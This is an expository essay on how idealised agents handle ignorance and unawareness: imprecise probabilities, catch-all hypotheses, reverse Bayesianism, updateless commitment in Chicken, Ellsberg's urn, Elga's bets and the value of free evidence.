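AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment, has a credal set of its own. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts from the fact that some programs in AIXI's prior eventually stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI can't leave them out. As a result, its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is called the semimeasure loss.

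Theorists have usually interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this and propose to treat it as ignorance. In one example, the first bit of a sequence is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which leaves 1/2 unassigned. If the missing half is the chance of death, the sequence has a 1/2 chance of ending before the first bit. If it represents ignorance, the sequence continues, and the agent's credal set contains every way of dividing the missing half between 0 and 1, so the probability that the first bit is 1 ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. A third option is to scale the two probabilities up to 1/2 each, which gives the agent a single probability for each bit again.

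For the credal set, Wyeth and Hutter measure the value of a policy by its Choquet integral, a generalised average that here equals the worst expected value over the set. Whether missing probability is interpreted as death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In another of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment stops making predictions. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 and always taking action 1 is worth 1, so the agent prefers action 1. If it means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst case after predictions stop is a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

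If rewards can be 0 but never negative, the worst case after the predictions run out is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations then give every policy the same value. They also show that worst-case values can be easier to approximate by computation than values under the death interpretation, though they say that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism. The standard AIXI has rewards between 0 and 1, so reading its missing probability as ignorance and assuming the worst doesn't change its choices, and a dogmatic prior can still stop it from exploring.

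## Possibilities the agent has not thought of

In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) uses "being aware of a claim" to mean being able to entertain it, and so being able to have some attitude towards it. An agent can't believe, doubt or suspend judgment about a claim it can't entertain. It can't leave the claim unweighted either, so a wider credal set doesn't help.

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against food poisoning. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of carrying Salmonella if the kitchen is clean and a 20 per cent chance if it is dirty. She tests five dishes, and all five test positive. It then occurs to her for the first time that the test strips may be contaminated and turn positive whatever they touch.

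Before she had that thought, an imprecise inspector would have been no better off than a precise one, because she would have assumed the strips were reliable in every distribution in her set. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can leave part of the world unspecified, but the possible outcomes must still be ones the agent can already describe.

*Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) applies this point to AI assistants. An assistant's estimate of its own uncertainty covers only what its description of the task includes, so the assistant may be confident just because that description is poor. Kaur and colleagues conclude that treating ignorance as uncertainty leads to premature commitment and brittle learning. Their position paper diagnoses a problem but leaves open whether an agent that represents ignorance differently would do better.

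### What the catch-all predicts

The inspector could have started with a catch-all, which Wenmackers and Romeijn define as the set of all probability distributions over the evidence except those produced by the stated hypotheses. The probability of five positive tests ranges from 0 to 1 across the distributions in this set.

Suppose the inspector gives the catch-all a probability of 0.05 and divides the rest equally between a clean and a dirty kitchen. Five positives have a probability of 0.00032 if the kitchen is dirty and one in ten billion if it is clean. After five positives, the probability of a dirty kitchen falls from 0.475 to 0.003 if the catch-all makes that result certain, but rises to almost 1 if the catch-all makes it impossible. She has no basis for choosing between these answers, so giving the catch-all even a small probability has made her other beliefs almost completely indefinite.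 Only their probabilities relative to each other remain definite. A dirty kitchen is now 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one, whatever the catch-all predicts.

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that the catch-all should have no numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop his suggestion into "open-minded Bayesianism", which has two forms. A "vocal" agent carries symbols for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood through every calculation. A "silent" agent leaves the catch-all out and states each probability assuming that one of its explicit hypotheses is true. Either way, the inspector learns how her hypotheses compare but not how probable any of them is. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation, but it is a serious one for somebody who has to decide whether to close a restaurant, because the expected value of closing it depends on how probable it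 is that the kitchen is dirty.

A precise agent could instead pick a likelihood for the catch-all, just as it picks a prior. Five dishes have 32 possible patterns of results. If the inspector's catch-all gives each pattern a probability of 1/32, five positives raise the catch-all's probability from 0.05 to 0.91. This is a useful warning that her stated hypotheses may be wrong, although it doesn't identify the problem. The catch-all also gains probability only when the stated hypotheses predict the results worse than guessing would, so this method would miss many subtler failures.

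De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* also defends the orthodox theory. She rejects the argument that the theory fails because it needs defective catch-all propositions, and holds that an agent's awareness grows when she becomes able to discern more possibilities. On that view, an inspector who thinks of contaminated strips has learned to distinguish a possibility she previously lumped together with others. This may make the catch-all legitimate, but the inspector still has to decide what it predicts.

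### Adding the new hypothesis

Once the inspector has thought that the strips might be contaminated, she needs to give that possibility a probability. The philosopher John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking some of its probability. He worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares. If the catch-all starts at 0.05 and every new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.00005. The log-loss bound implies that starting with such a low probability is a modest handicap for an agent that only observes. Earman also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically unlike the old ones.

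Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the shrinking shares by giving the catch-all no definite value. They recommend that an agent stay "silent" while its hypotheses are unchanged and become "vocal" when it thinks of a new one. The inspector then asks what prior she should have given to contaminated strips and applies Bayes' rule to the evidence she already has. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. Even if she gives contaminated strips a prior of one in a thousand, they are still about six times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

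Using old evidence in this way is risky, because people can invent hypotheses to fit it. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent already considers that hypothesis. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those results, followed by a particular sequence. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, while the fair coin gives them about one in a million. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, the new hypothesis ends up about 1,000 times as probable as the fair coin. A few more tosses will probably refute it, but by then somebody may have proposed another. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's agent lacks the usual guarantee that its predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis.

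The same paper restores a version of the guarantee with a "forward-looking" agent. This agent treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the agent itself did, so the hypothesis can gain support only from new data. The five positives then no longer count in favour of contaminated strips, so the inspector has to test more dishes. Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory, and much of that explanation is lost with a forward-looking agent.

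Their framework also doesn't determine when the inspector should start looking for a new hypothesis. They suggest that a search typically begins when every stated hypothesis gave the evidence a very low probability and other evidence could have had a higher one. The second condition is necessary because any particular sequence of a thousand coin tosses is very improbable, so low probability alone would always prompt a search. Five positives meet this condition, since a dirty kitchen produces five negatives about a third of the time.

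### Reverse Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector keeps the probabilities of her old hypotheses in the same ratio when she adds a new one. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) derives this rule from axioms about choice. In its model, a state assigns one of the consequences the agent knows about to each act it knows about, so two acts and two consequences make four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. One of the paper's examples is Columbus, who could consider drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent.

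At each level of awareness, the agent maximises expected utility. Further axioms connect its choices before and after a discovery. It must rank lotteries over familiar consequences as it did before. If two acts have the same results in all the new states, it must rank them as it did before it discovered those states. A similar axiom covers the discovery of new acts. Karni and Vierø prove that an agent satisfying these axioms keeps the ratios between its old probabilities. For example, if it assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possibilities and now assigns 0.1 to a new one, the old probabilities become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. This is called reverse Bayesianism because Bayes' rule would restore the old probabilities if the agent later learned that the new possibility was false.

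The axioms do not determine the value 0.1. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not determine the prior either. That is true, but an ordinary Bayesian chooses a prior once, while this agent must make a similar choice after every discovery, possibly with little evidence to guide it.

Sometimes an agent can learn how often to expect something new. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), an agent samples objects and has beliefs about meeting kinds it has never seen. Suppose it draws marbles from a bag. After N draws, it gives a colour seen n times a probability of n/(N + 2), and gives a probability of 2/(N + 2) to the next marble being a new colour. After three blues, two greens and a red, it gives blue 3/8, green 2/8, red 1/8 and a new colour 2/8. If the next marble is yellow, the probabilities of blue, green and red drop to 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9,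 which keeps their ratios the same. This precise agent has a sensible probability for a colour it can't name, because it can observe and count the times it draws a colour not seen before. Contaminated strips are harder to allow for, because they produce the same positive results as infected dishes.

### When a discovery should change the ratios

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that reverse Bayesianism fails, at least in the general form that Richard Bradley endorses, and that no plausible restriction rescues it. The appendix to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness*, which also credits Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson with the objection, summarises it as the claim that becoming aware of a possibility can be evidence about how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other.

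The inspector, for example, thought a dirty kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one after five positives. If the strips are contaminated, the positives are not evidence about the kitchen, so her odds should return almost to even. With equal priors for the three hypotheses, and strip contamination equally likely in dirty and clean kitchens, the probability that the kitchen is dirty is now 0.5002. If she kept the old ratio between "dirty" and "clean", she would still be convinced that the kitchen is dirty because of tests she no longer trusts.

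A defender can answer that the rule applies to narrower claims. The ratio between "dirty, with good strips" and "clean, with good strips" is still 3.2 million, as Wenmackers and Romeijn calculated. But before the discovery the inspector didn't distinguish "dirty" from "dirty, with good strips", and the rule doesn't determine which of them should get the old probability. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos responds to Mahtani's cases by separating two steps: the agent first revises what it is aware of, then extends its beliefs to the new claims. Roussos argues that a rule for the second step needs a theory of the first. Mahtani proposes considering the attitudes that agents are disposed to have towards claims they are not yet aware of. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022), Bradley replies to critics of his account of growing awareness.

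Another reply is that many discoveries also bring ordinary information. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) treats such a discovery as an expansion of awareness that keeps the old ratios, followed by conditioning that may change them. Suppose the agent with beliefs of 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.1 also learns that half of the cases covered by the first possibility cannot occur. Its beliefs become about 0.29, 0.35, 0.23 and 0.13, so the second possibility is now more probable than the first. This keeps reverse Bayesianism as a rule for pure growth in awareness, but the rule gives less guidance, because the agent must work out which part of a discovery is information before it knows whether to keep the ratios.

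A new possibility can be harder to handle when someone else raises it. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, point out that a disclosure can give someone information as well as expand their awareness. The person who mentions the possibility may also have a motive. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a principal offers contracts to an agent whose type it doesn't know, and the agent's message can make the principal aware of further types. The principal keeps the old probability ratios only among the types it cannot rule out after hearing the message.

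### Expecting to be surprised

These rules apply once an agent has made a discovery. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) also considers how an agent makes one. The agent in the paper assigns probabilities to causal models, chooses actions for their payoffs and for what they may reveal, and sees some of the results.

In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting the snakes to disappear. Local people breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the number of snakes rises. The governor's model gave this outcome a probability of zero, so he knows the model is wrong. He adopts a better one and withdraws the bounty. But Halpern and colleagues supply the better model themselves, by stipulating what he will believe if his current beliefs fail. They describe this as the analyst's account of how he reacts,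 and he need not have the fallback in mind beforehand. The example therefore shows how an agent can notice that his model has failed, but it doesn't explain how he comes up with a new one.

Another example is an imaginary tribe who believe the sun rises only because they perform a ritual before dawn. They never skip the ritual, so, like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, they never see evidence that could correct them.

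A wrong model can also survive evidence against it because no single observation is impossible under it. In a third example, an agent chooses between left and right. One of its models gives right a 75 per cent chance of success and left 50 per cent, and the other reverses the figures. Both actually succeed half the time. The results of each choice favour the model that recommends the other, so the agent switches for ever, as a Thompson-sampling agent with two wrong models can. The switching does no harm while those are its only options. But if the agent could also take a certain reward of 0.6, where a success is worth 1, it would always refuse, because it would always expect at least 0.625 from the better-looking side. It would lose an average of 0.1 a round, although a simple tally of successes would reveal the error.

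Halpern and colleagues then let the agent suspect that its models are incomplete. It can't describe what is missing, but it has an estimate ξ(a) of the probability that action a will produce something its models can't explain. It also has a figure v* for the total future value of such a discovery. If it values rewards one period later at a fraction δ of their present value, then

value of a = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected payoff + δ × expected value of continuing)

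Suppose a day with the ritual is worth 9 to the tribe, they expect a day without it to be worth 0, and δ is 0.9. Performing the ritual forever is worth 90. Skipping it once, discovering nothing and then resuming it for good is worth 81. If they value a discovery at 100 and expect none from the ritual, they skip it only if they think the chance of a discovery is above 47 per cent. If a day with the ritual is worth only 1, a chance just above 1 per cent is enough. Halpern and colleagues observe that the prospect of something unknown attracts an agent mainly when its familiar options are poor.

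A further rule, τ, revises ξ after each observation, so an agent that has been surprised several times can come to expect more surprises. Without ξ, it would trust its latest model completely, however many earlier ones had failed. The formal model doesn't specify τ, ξ or v*, so it doesn't determine how often the tribe should skip the ritual. If ξ is too low and ordinary mornings don't change it, the tribe will never find out. Halpern and colleagues call this an introspective steady state. How much an agent should explore in such conditions is disputed.

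The numbers ξ and v* give the agent a probability and a value for the unknown, but no description of it. Karni and Vierø (2016) had already assigned probabilities to discovering unknown consequences, and utilities to consequences that may not exist. These agents acknowledge their unawareness but use ordinary expected value to decide how to act on it.

### Commitments made before a discovery

An agent may also discover a new possibility after committing to a plan. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its initial point of view and follows it whatever it later observes. This can help when others can predict the agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, uses the example of a game of Chicken in which the other driver predicts Alice's policy perfectly and moves first. If Alice will dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when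 he dares, he dares and she gets −1. Alice therefore commits to daring, even though a crash would give her −10.

Alice hasn't considered that some drivers dare whatever they predict, and her model rules out the other driver daring. The Center on Long-Term Risk assumes that she thinks of this possibility when the other driver dares. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery, keeps to its plan and crashes. An open-minded one asks what probability p it should have given to such a driver at the start, and adopts the policy that would have been best with that prior. Always daring would have been worth −10p and swerving in response to a dare −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves if p is above 1/10.

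She does not update p after seeing the other driver dare. If p is 0.05, she still dares and crashes, even though a normal driver who predicted this would have swerved. An ordinary Bayesian would swerve, so a normal driver who foresaw that would dare. Her behaviour depends heavily on p. If she gave the two kinds of driver equal probability, p would be 1/2 and she would swerve. The Center calls that an unrealistic way to set the prior and leaves open how to set it.

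Open-mindedness also lets other people exploit Alice. If a normal driver knows that p will be above 1/10, he can dare on purpose to make her think of crazy drivers and give way. The Center describes another version of the rule, under which she returns to her original policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her. She then always dares, which is worth −10p. By her revised beliefs, this is worse than swerving. The Center shows that no version can always be both optimal by the agent's revised beliefs and safe from exploitation, and it prefers the optimal one.

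The paper addresses the concern that AI systems might rush into commitments to get ahead of rivals before they have thought of everything relevant. It leaves open when an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded. An agent might do so because others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

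## Arguments from decision theory for and against separating ignorance

Most of the dispute over imprecise probabilities has been about choice rather than learning. Some arguments concern a single bet, after which the agent learns nothing that matters. Others concern a series of choices and bear on what an agent is willing to find out.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard argument for keeping some ignorance out of an agent's probabilities comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). It describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between winning $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red and winning $100 if it is black, and then between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

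People very often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. The argument assumes only that $100 is better than nothing, so a dislike of risk can't explain the choices.

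The choices also violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options pay the same amount in some event, the size of that amount should not affect the choice between them. Here the event is drawing a yellow ball, which pays nothing on either of the first two bets and $100 on either of the others.

An imprecise agent that uses maximin makes these choices. It knows that red has a probability of 1/3, but its credal set allows any probability from 0 to 2/3 for black.

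| Bet | Probability of winning | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Ellsberg points out that older rules for choosing under complete ignorance don't produce this pattern. A person who considered only the worst possible payoff would be indifferent among all the bets, because each can pay nothing. Maximin gives a different answer because it ranks bets by their worst expected value, which takes the known odds into account.

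In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived maximin from conditions on an agent's preferences. Their conditions are weaker than the ones Savage used to derive a single distribution, and they yield a set of distributions instead. One condition is that mixing each of two options with the same fixed payment must not reverse the agent's preference between them. Another is that if the agent is indifferent between two options, it must like a mixture of them at least as much. For example, half a bet on black and half a bet on yellow together pay $50 unless the ball is red. This mixture is worth $33 whatever the proportion of black to yellow, although each full bet has a worst-case value of zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent meeting these and some less controversial conditions chooses as if it had a closed, convex credal set and used maximin.

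The theorem constructs the set from the agent's choices, so a wide set may reflect great ignorance or just great caution.

### Are the choices reasonable?

Ellsberg's main evidence is that many people stand by their choices after he shows them the conflict with Savage's principles. He reports that Savage himself was one of them. Others, such as the economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, obeyed the principles or said they would. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally. They show that thoughtful people can endorse the choices, which is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the choices are reasonable.

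He attributes the pattern to ambiguity, a quality of the evidence that depends on its amount, type, reliability and consistency. Someone can judge two events equally likely and still ask how far to trust that judgment. In another of his examples, one urn contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another contains 50 of each. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but prefer to draw from the urn whose contents they know. If they first see a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn, split evenly between the colours, they become somewhat less reluctant to use it.

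The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people who make these choices are misapplying a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have influenced the odds. If the experimenter could fill the urn after deciding which bets to offer, a precise agent that expected the worst would be right to make the usual choices. It would bet on red in the first choice, because there might be no black balls, and on "black or yellow" in the second, because there might be no yellow ones. But in Ellsberg's problem the contents of the urn are the same for both choices, so the possibility of rigging doesn't justify them.

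An agent that must bet on the unknown urn, but may choose the colour, can toss a fair coin to decide. If a share p of the balls are red, the agent wins with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, as with the known urn. Ellsberg mentions this strategy in connection with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's experiments with students. The strategy weakens the case for paying extra to use the known urn, if the agent follows the coin. But once the coin has selected red, a maximin agent with a vacuous belief about the urn values the bet at zero and would like to withdraw.

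These arguments establish little about learning. An agent could learn about an urn by updating a single second-order distribution, as any Bayesian does, and still demand a premium for betting on it. Ellsberg's choices are therefore compatible with using one distribution to form beliefs, though they rule out maximising expected value with it.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga argues against imprecise probabilities with two bets on an event H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent cares only about money, knows that it will be offered A and then B, and gets no new evidence in between. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is worse whether or not it rains.

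A precise agent always takes at least one of bets A and B, because A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 0.6 and B is worth taking if it is above 0.4. Under maximality, an imprecise agent whose probability for H runs from 0.1 to 0.8 may do worse, refusing A because H might be probable and then refusing B because H might be improbable. Elga says a perfectly rational agent would never refuse both, but admits he has no further argument for this.

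Elga considers several ways for an imprecise agent to avoid refusing both bets. One is to evaluate each bet with the midpoint of the agent's interval, here 0.45. The agent would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and Elga objects that evidence too poor to fix a probability can't fix a price either. In a later list of corrections, he accepts Moss's point that the midpoint rule also fails to reproduce the behaviour of a precise agent. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen and the agent's probability for each runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The rule values a $100 ticket on each event at $45, for a total of $135, although the three tickets together are worth exactly $100.

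The agent could also narrow its beliefs to fit its actions. After refusing A, it would keep only probabilities for H of at least 0.6, and would therefore accept B. Elga objects that someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would then become confident of rain by putting on the poncho, despite having learned nothing about the weather. This proposal would be especially harmful for a learner, because an arbitrary first choice would remove hypotheses that later evidence might have supported.

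The most successful reply is that an agent should take its own later choices into account. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through this reply for maximin, which would reject either bet if it were offered alone. If the agent has already taken A, adding B guarantees $5, while refusing B has a worst expected value of −$5. If it has refused A, taking B has a worst expected value of −$7.50, so it will refuse B as well. The choice about A is therefore between $5 and nothing, so the agent takes both bets. Mahtani reports that Elga has conceded this point.

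Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also criticises Elga for evaluating each bet without regard to the choices before and after it. He proves that at least one kind of imprecise agent satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, though the most permissive kinds still violate it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise conclude that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of choices.

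An agent using maximality can't rely on foresight as easily, because its rule will permit either answer to B and so it can't work out which it will give. Mahtani argues that imprecise agents generally bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, which would undermine the appeal to foresight for maximin too. This seems less worrying for an agent with an explicit credal set and a fixed rule, since it can calculate its later choices. But a precise agent doesn't need foresight. If someone offered it A without mentioning B, it would still take at least one of the bets, whereas the maximin agent would refuse both.

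### When free evidence is unwelcome

In Elga's example, the agent learns nothing between the bets. A precise agent has an advantage when it can learn something before it chooses. As the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967, such an agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts.

Let a* be the act that the agent would choose without the evidence. Its expected utility is an average of its expected utilities after each possible piece of evidence e, weighted by how probable each e is. Once the agent has seen e, it can still choose a*, and it will choose something else only if that looks better. So

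Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e) ≥ Σ P(e) × EU(a* | e) = EU(a*)

The left-hand side is the value of looking first, and the right-hand side is that of acting at once. Looking is strictly better if some possible evidence would make the agent strictly prefer a different act from the one it would choose now. For instance, an agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias raises its chance of guessing the next toss correctly from 1/2 to 2/3 by watching one toss first. If a correct guess wins 100 euros, the agent should pay up to about 16.70 euros to watch.

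The proof assumes that the evidence is free, that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and that looking has no side effects, such as alerting a rival. It also uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. An agent that thinks a coin's chance of heads must be 0.4 or 0.6 expects that watching many tosses will raise its chance of guessing the next one correctly to about 60 per cent. If the coin is fair, watching won't help. Good's theorem therefore guarantees that a precise agent is willing to look, but not that it will benefit.

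A maximin agent can lack even this willingness, because of dilation. The agent in the earlier example would rather have a ticket that pays 100 euros if a fair coin lands heads than 40 euros in cash. But if it heard whether "heads" has the same truth value as an unrelated claim about which it is completely ignorant, it would take the cash, whatever the answer. The ticket is worth 50 euros to it now, so if it foresees the switch, it will pay up to 10 euros not to hear the answer.

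No member of the credal set gives a reason to do this. Under a member that gives the unrelated claim a probability of 0.9, the best plan is to keep the ticket after "agree" and take the cash after "disagree", which makes the whole procedure worth 65 euros. Under every member, evidence that can guide the later choice is worth zero or more. But maximin uses the member that is most pessimistic about the ticket, and that member changes with the answer. It gives the unrelated claim a probability of 0 after "agree" and 1 after "disagree".

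In 2008, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined whether an agent should ever pay to remain ignorant. An agent with a single ordinary distribution never should, but one that applies maximin to a set of distributions may. They also found exceptions for agents with a single distribution whose probabilities add up correctly over finitely many possibilities but not over infinitely many. Good's theorem therefore depends on countable additivity, which most Bayesians take for granted. In 2016, Bradley and Steele defended imprecise probabilities against the charge that paying to remain ignorant is a fatal problem for them.

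One defence of the imprecise agent is that it sensibly refuses free evidence because it can predict that it would choose badly after seeing it. This is true, but the refusal is still bad for learning. Refusing free evidence is a direct form of premature commitment, and here the imprecise agent, unlike the precise one, does it.

The damage may be smaller if the agent looks ahead. Suppose it will also learn whether the unrelated claim is true before it has to choose. The two answers together reveal how the coin landed, so the agent can take the ticket on heads and the cash on tails, a plan worth 70 euros under every member. It would pay up to 20 euros for both answers, but up to 10 to avoid hearing only the first. A short-sighted maximin agent might therefore refuse the first answer even when the second would follow.

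### Plans that the agent will want to abandon

This agent wants to keep the ticket whatever it hears, but knows that it will change its mind. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it will want to abandon its plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The same problem arises with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the maximin agent has chosen "black or yellow", and someone will tell it whether the ball is yellow and then let it switch to "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the probability of red runs from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3, so the agent switches. By its original beliefs, planning to switch in this case lowers its worst-case expected value from $67 to $33, so it would pay up to $33 not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

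Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this aversion to information as a reason to reject the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. In a reply the same year, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi argued that such results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when an agent lacks precise probabilities. The agent must give something up. It can pay to avoid the evidence, which means losing information, or it can change its credal set or bind itself to its original plan.

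In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed changing the set to make it "rectangular". A set is rectangular if combining any member's probabilities for what the agent will learn next with any members' probabilities given each thing it might learn always produces another member. A maximin agent whose set is rectangular, and who updates every member by Bayes' rule, never wants to abandon its plan.

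The condition causes a serious problem for Ellsberg's urn. One member of the agent's original set gives yellow a probability of zero, and another implies that the ball is certainly red if it isn't yellow. Combining them gives red a probability of 1, and another combination gives it only 1/9. The agent must therefore allow any probability from 1/9 to 1 for red, although it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. It then chooses "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", so it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. The required set also depends on what the agent expects to learn. If it expected to learn whether the ball is red, its original set would already be rectangular.

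An agent with a rectangular set of probability distributions can still learn. After any history, the distributions added to make the set rectangular leave the agent's range of probabilities for the next observation unchanged, so that range can still narrow as data arrive. However, they can widen its range of probabilities for events further ahead. This may lower the worst-case value of a long experiment but not the value of a safe option, so a maximin agent may explore less.

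An agent that keeps to its plan avoids this enlargement of its beliefs. In the urn example, it would keep betting on black after learning that the ball isn't yellow. The infra-Bayesian update has the same effect because it retains the value of outcomes that did not happen. The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on those outcomes. A new agent with the same credal set and remaining options would bet on red.

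Elga presses this objection with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has already refused bet A, a rule of keeping to plans may require her to accept bet B. If B is the only bet on offer, she is free to refuse it. B has the same consequences for her either way, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept it only in the first case. Philosophers who favour "resolute choice", such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, answer that agents who keep their plans do better at getting what they want. This answer is persuasive when the agent foresaw everything relevant, but much less so when it has discovered a possibility its plan left out, as with a driver who commits to daring before thinking of opponents who never swerve.

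### Imprecise beliefs without maximin

Maximin also has a fault that doesn't depend on updating. Though often recommended as a cautious rule, it is cautious only about ignorance to which the agent assigns no probabilities. Suppose an agent is completely ignorant about whether a new market will open. A deposit earns 5,000 euros if it opens and 1 euro if it doesn't. A venture earns 50 euros if the market opens. Otherwise, it has a 99 per cent chance of losing 1,000 euros and a 1 per cent chance of winning 99,200, which is worth 2 euros on average. A maximin agent picks the venture, because its worst expected value is 2 euros and the deposit's is 1. A precise agent would pick the deposit if it gave the market even a 1 in 4,000 chance of opening.

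A precise agent that dislikes large losses can express this in its utilities, by treating a loss of 1,000 euros as more than 1,000 times as bad as a loss of one euro. Critics of maximin conclude that all sensible caution belongs in the utilities. They are right about the venture, which a maximin agent with suitable utilities would also avoid. But Ellsberg's bets have only two possible payoffs, so no choice of utilities can give a precise agent the common preferences. Whether utilities are enough therefore depends on whether those preferences are reasonable.

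Maximin makes an agent with vacuous beliefs extremely cautious. If the agent had no opinion about whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, it would refuse to risk one cent to win a million euros by betting on either side, because each bet loses in the worst case. A precise agent that gave each side a probability of 1/2 would take either bet.

The best case for imprecise beliefs rests on the premise that an agent's opinions should be no more definite than its evidence and its principles for weighing evidence support. This case doesn't rely on maximin. If nothing favours 0.5 over 0.4 or 0.6, an agent that adopts 0.5 adds an opinion for which it has no reason. Defenders reject the reply that precise beliefs lead to better decisions, because a decision is better in expectation only relative to some distribution, and the dispute is about which distribution to use. But one can compare agents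 by their regret in a particular environment without choosing a distribution over environments. An overall ranking needs weights only when different agents do well in different environments.

Such defenders usually prefer maximality, under which lacking a definite opinion differs from thinking two possibilities equally likely. Suppose that a policy does as much good if it works as it does harm if it fails, and that an imprecise agent's probabilities of success range from 0.3 to 0.7. Each report the agent then receives is 1.2 times as probable if the policy works as if it doesn't. A precise agent that began at 0.5 would support the policy after one report. The imprecise agent's beliefs change with every report, but its choice isn't settled until the fifth, when all its probabilities favour the policy.

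This delay changes how evidence affects action, and it can be a sensible safeguard against a weak signal. But it doesn't mean that the imprecise agent learns better, because a precise agent that began at 0.3 would wait exactly as long. While the imprecise agent waits, maximality permits either choice, so the agent has to decide on other grounds, such as fairness or a duty to particular people. If those grounds favour an option that yields no evidence, the remaining reports may never arrive.

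### Experiments that take several steps

Elga's bets bear on learning less directly than Good's theorem, but they show what can go wrong when an agent carries out an inquiry in stages. Suppose a farmer can pay 10 euros for a soil sample and another 10 to have it analysed. Under different members of the farmer's credal set, the analysis is worth between 5 and 40 euros. The whole experiment is worth between −15 and 20 euros after costs, so maximality permits the farmer to begin. Once the farmer has bought the sample, the analysis is worth between −5 and 30 euros after its cost, so maximality also permits stopping there. The farmer would then have spent 10 euros and learned nothing, which is worse than not starting under every member of the set. A maximin farmer would avoid this loss by not buying the sample.

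An imprecise agent can prevent the waste without using maximin. It picks one probability function from its set and follows the plan that is best by that function. Because the agent updates the function by Bayes' rule, each later step of the plan is still best by the updated function, so maximality still permits it. Good's theorem also applies to that function, so the agent has no reason to avoid free evidence.

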